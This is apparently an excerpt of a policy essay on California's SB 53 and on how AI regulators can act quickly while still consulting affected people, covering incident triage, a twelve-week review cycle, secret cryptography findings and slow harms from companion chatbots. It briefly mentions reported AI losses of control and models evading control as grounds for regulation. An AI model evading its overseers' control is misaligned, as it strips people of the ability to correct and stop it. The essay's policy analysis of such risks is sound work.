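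An earlier version of the bill would have allowed quicker changes, because it let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that, to address opponents' concerns, legislators removed this power and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also narrowed several categories of reportable incident to cover only incidents that cause actual harm. The opponents the committee listed were industry groups, although Anthropic supported the bill. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) likewise reports that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Industry wanted less flexibility here because the Attorney General could have used the power to extend the law to more companies.

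The summer's incidents then forced a much faster review. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, giving officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He asked them to consider widening the definition of reportable incidents to cover losses of control like those reported that summer. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results two days after the deadline. They include minimum standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit recursive self-improvement.

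Officials produced these far-reaching proposals in two months, but the announcement says they consulted only four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. The experts were well qualified and included a law professor who works on AI alignment and a former acting head of the White House science office. None took part as a patient, a worker or someone an AI system had harmed. California's open review, by contrast, was slow and covered only three definitions.

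### Choices in putting SB 53 into practice

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to make such laws work. The report argues that SB 53 can ease the evidence dilemma by producing information for later policies. It identifies several choices that will shape the results, including which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and which incident reports to examine first.

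The level of detail in a framework matters because SB 53 holds large developers to their own promises. A promise to "address severe risks appropriately" is much harder to break than a promise to run a named test every three months, so companies have a reason to be vague. More detailed frameworks go out of date sooner, but this is manageable because SB 53 already allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state could require every framework to include numerical thresholds and let companies revise the numbers in public.

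How officials triage reports will determine whether they hear from affected people at all. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports and may ignore the public's. An overworked official would naturally read the developers' reports first. Yet users of companion chatbots described dependence and distress years before researchers tested for them. Officials could guard against missing such problems by reading a random sample of public reports, which would take little time. If 2% of reports described the same new problem, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

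The Carnegie report also shows how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. There is no sign that these moves influenced their conclusions. Still, a regulator who consults only this pool will hear from many people who have worked together or may soon work for the companies concerned.

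### Which questions to ask whom

A regulator can consult more people without slowing down if it asks each group only what that group is well placed to answer. This requires separating questions of fact from questions of value, for example when the regulator is worried that a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks.

Evaluators can't test for every harm, and choosing which ones to test for involves both facts and values. Technicians can say whether an intruder could stop a hospital's infusion pumps, but patients should have a say in whether that would be worse than a leak of psychiatric records. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) argues that benchmarks mainly measure a system's immediate output and miss what happens when people act on it. It calls for stakeholders to help decide what to measure, and cites a procedure from the Alan Turing Institute that begins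 by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm.

How much risk to accept is a value judgment. Specialists can estimate the risk and the developer can estimate the costs, but neither has a better claim than patients, staff or taxpayers to set the limit. Officials should set it before they see the test results, because once the results are out, everyone will know which limit suits them.

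Interpreting a test result is mostly a question of fact. If a model completes four of ten practice attacks, evaluators and security researchers should judge what this means for a real network, and putting the question to a vote wouldn't make their answer more accurate. Other people can still correct mistaken assumptions, such as that a hospital could go back to paper records during an attack. Deciding how much evidence to require also involves a value judgement, because it depends on how much worse it would be to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

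The choice of remedy depends on both facts and values. Security researchers can say whether training the model to refuse certain requests would stop a determined criminal. The developer knows what each remedy would cost, but it has an interest in presenting the cheap ones as sufficient, so officials should ask for evidence. Deciding who should bear the burden requires a value judgment. Switching off the model might protect patients at one hospital while depriving another hospital of the tool it uses to find weaknesses in its network, so patients at both hospitals have a stake in the decision.

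When officials review the remedy, they need to find out whether break-ins fell and what else changed, and then judge whether the benefit was worth the burden. They especially need to hear from people who lost the use of the model, many of whom won't have answered the original consultation because they didn't know the decision would affect them.

### A twelve-week cycle

A regulator could act as fast as California did in the autumn of 2026 and still hear from affected people if it recruited and trained them beforehand. The table gives an example schedule for a regulator with the power to restrict a model.

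| Time after the alert | What the regulator does | Who contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | Imposes a temporary measure and publishes the reasons and an end date | Evaluators and the developer |
| By the end of week 2 | Gets written advice from a standing panel of affected people | Patients, hospital staff and small businesses |
| Weeks 3–8 | Holds an open consultation and has the test repeated | Anyone, and independent testers |
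| Weeks 9–11 | Checks disputed facts and drafts a decision | Specialists, the developer and the panel |
| Week 12 | Keeps, changes or drops the measure, with reasons | The regulator alone |

The standing panel might have 30 paid members who serve for two years and learn about AI before any alert arrives. They would explain how the harm and the temporary measure would affect people's lives, and point out anyone the regulator has overlooked. Thirty people are too few to represent the public's view of acceptable risk, so once a year the regulator could ask a larger, randomly chosen group, much as Taiwan did for online fraud. The regulator should publish the panel's advice as soon as it arrives and use the final decision to respond to each point, so that outsiders can see what the advice changed.

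The decision rule for alerts shows how new evidence could lead to each of the three outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the temporary measure lets only approved security firms use the model's hacking abilities, at a cost of £24 million over the twelve weeks. A dangerous model would cause £200 million of damage in that time, and the measure would prevent half of it. If an alert puts the chance of danger at 30%, the measure prevents an expected £30 million of damage, so it is worth imposing. If an equally accurate and independent repeat test also raises an alert, the chance of danger rises to 77%. Another twelve weeks would prevent an expected £77 million of damage, so the regulator should keep the measure. If the repeat test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9% and the expected benefit to only £9 million, so the regulator should drop the measure.

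Stakeholder input could produce a better option than either. For example, hospital security staff might explain during the consultation that criminals mainly need help with one step, and that restricting only this step would cost £6 million and prevent 40% of the damage. Even after the reassuring repeat test, this restriction would prevent almost £7 million of expected damage, so the regulator should narrow the measure instead of dropping it.

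If the regulator misses the week-12 deadline, the measure should lapse. Otherwise a temporary restriction could become permanent without anyone having to defend it. But automatic expiry would tempt a developer to hand over documents late, so the regulator should be able to extend the measure once, by a few weeks, if the developer caused the delay.

Models could also improve a great deal during the cycle. At the fastest rates the AI Security Institute has found, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would triple or quadruple in twelve weeks. A measure that names one model might be obsolete by the time the regulator decides. It would be better for measures to cover any model that reaches a stated level of ability.

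The number of false alarms is probably the greatest practical weakness. If 70% of alerts are wrong, most cycles will end with the regulator dropping a measure that cost companies money and took up the panel's time. Panel members may stop taking alerts seriously, and companies will have good reason to complain. The regulator could reserve the full cycle for alerts that justify restricting a model and respond to weaker ones by asking for documents or another test.

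### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Open consultation depends on people being able to see the evidence, but AI companies could not safely publish the weaknesses they found in cryptography in late 2026. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments, medical records and private messages secure. If a company published a serious weakness, criminals could exploit it before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems.

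OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the weaknesses they had found. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which didn't announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

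Outsiders can't check whether "no immediate threat" is right. The companies have a commercial interest in continuing their research. The National Security Agency protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. These interests are good reasons to have independent cryptographers with security clearance examine the evidence, though they don't show that anyone is being dishonest.

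Restricting access to the findings would fit the first stage of the twelve-week cycle, and the companies have already done that themselves. The panel and the open consultation could also still be useful, because much of what the regulator needs to know isn't secret. Cryptographers plan replacements using a simple comparison. Data are at risk if

x + y > z,

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it will take to replace the current protection, and z is how long it will be before someone can break it. Criminals can copy encrypted records today and wait until they can read them. If a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and needs three years to replace its systems, an attack that becomes possible in ten years will expose records it is creating now.

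Only z depends on the secret findings. Hospitals, banks and their suppliers can estimate y, and patients can explain why a psychiatric diagnosis or an HIV test should stay private for life. A sudden consultation about one encryption method would suggest that it was weak, but the regulator could hide this by asking about several widely used methods at once.

Secrecy is most useful if people use the time it gains to replace vulnerable systems. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If other researchers had a 5% chance each month of finding the same weakness, they would have a 46% chance of finding it within a year. A pause in two American companies' research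 wouldn't change that chance much, and it might delay the search for better protection.

SB 53 is a partial model for handling secret evidence. A developer can redact sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. A regulator could add a date for reconsidering the secrecy. In week 12, it could publish its decision and the reviewers' level of confidence, and promise to release the remaining reasons once most systems no longer use the vulnerable method. This would be much weaker than an ordinary consultation because affected people would have to trust reviewers they couldn't question about the evidence, though they could at least help choose those reviewers.

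### Harms that build slowly

The cryptography findings would at least set off an alert, but a harm that builds slowly may never do so because no single event is serious enough. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in "a single incident". The incident must also involve weapons, crimes committed without human oversight or a model evading control. If a chatbot gradually left 100,000 teenagers without close friends, that harm would fall outside the definition, although California has other laws on companion chatbots.

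Ordinary capability tests are also likely to miss such a harm, since each chatbot reply may be harmless on its own. Schwartz and colleagues recommend studying systems in normal use and point out that stakeholders can reveal gradual declines. But the people affected may not notice a slow change in themselves. A teenager who sees her friends a little less each month may find this normal by the end of the year. Her teacher might spot the difference by comparing this year's class with earlier ones.

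The regulator can create its own alert by measuring the same thing regularly and adding up small changes. Suppose it surveys 1,000 teenagers every three months and 5% initially say they have no close friends. A later result of 6% means little by itself, because chance alone could move the figure by about 1.5 percentage points either way. The regulator could instead keep a running total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 5.5),

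where xₜ is the latest percentage. The total grows only when the result is more than half a point above the original 5%, and it can't fall below zero. If the next three surveys give 6%, 6.5% and 7%, the total rises to 0.5, 1.5 and then 3. A regulator that had set its alert at 3 would act after nine months, while one waiting for a single result of 8% would still be waiting.

The alert wouldn't show that chatbots were responsible, because a change in schools or social media could have the same effect. The twelve-week cycle is too short to settle this, because a randomised trial that recruits teenagers and then follows them for three months would still be running when the regulator had to decide. The temporary measure should therefore be mild, such as a requirement that companies preserve their data and offer a version of the chatbot that encourages users to see friends. At week 12 the regulator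 could order the trial, set a date for the results, and say what size of effect would lead it to require a redesign.

The survey also has to start early. If the regulator waits until most teenagers use companion chatbots, it won't know how many had close friends beforehand, and the few who don't use a chatbot may be too unusual to make a fair comparison.
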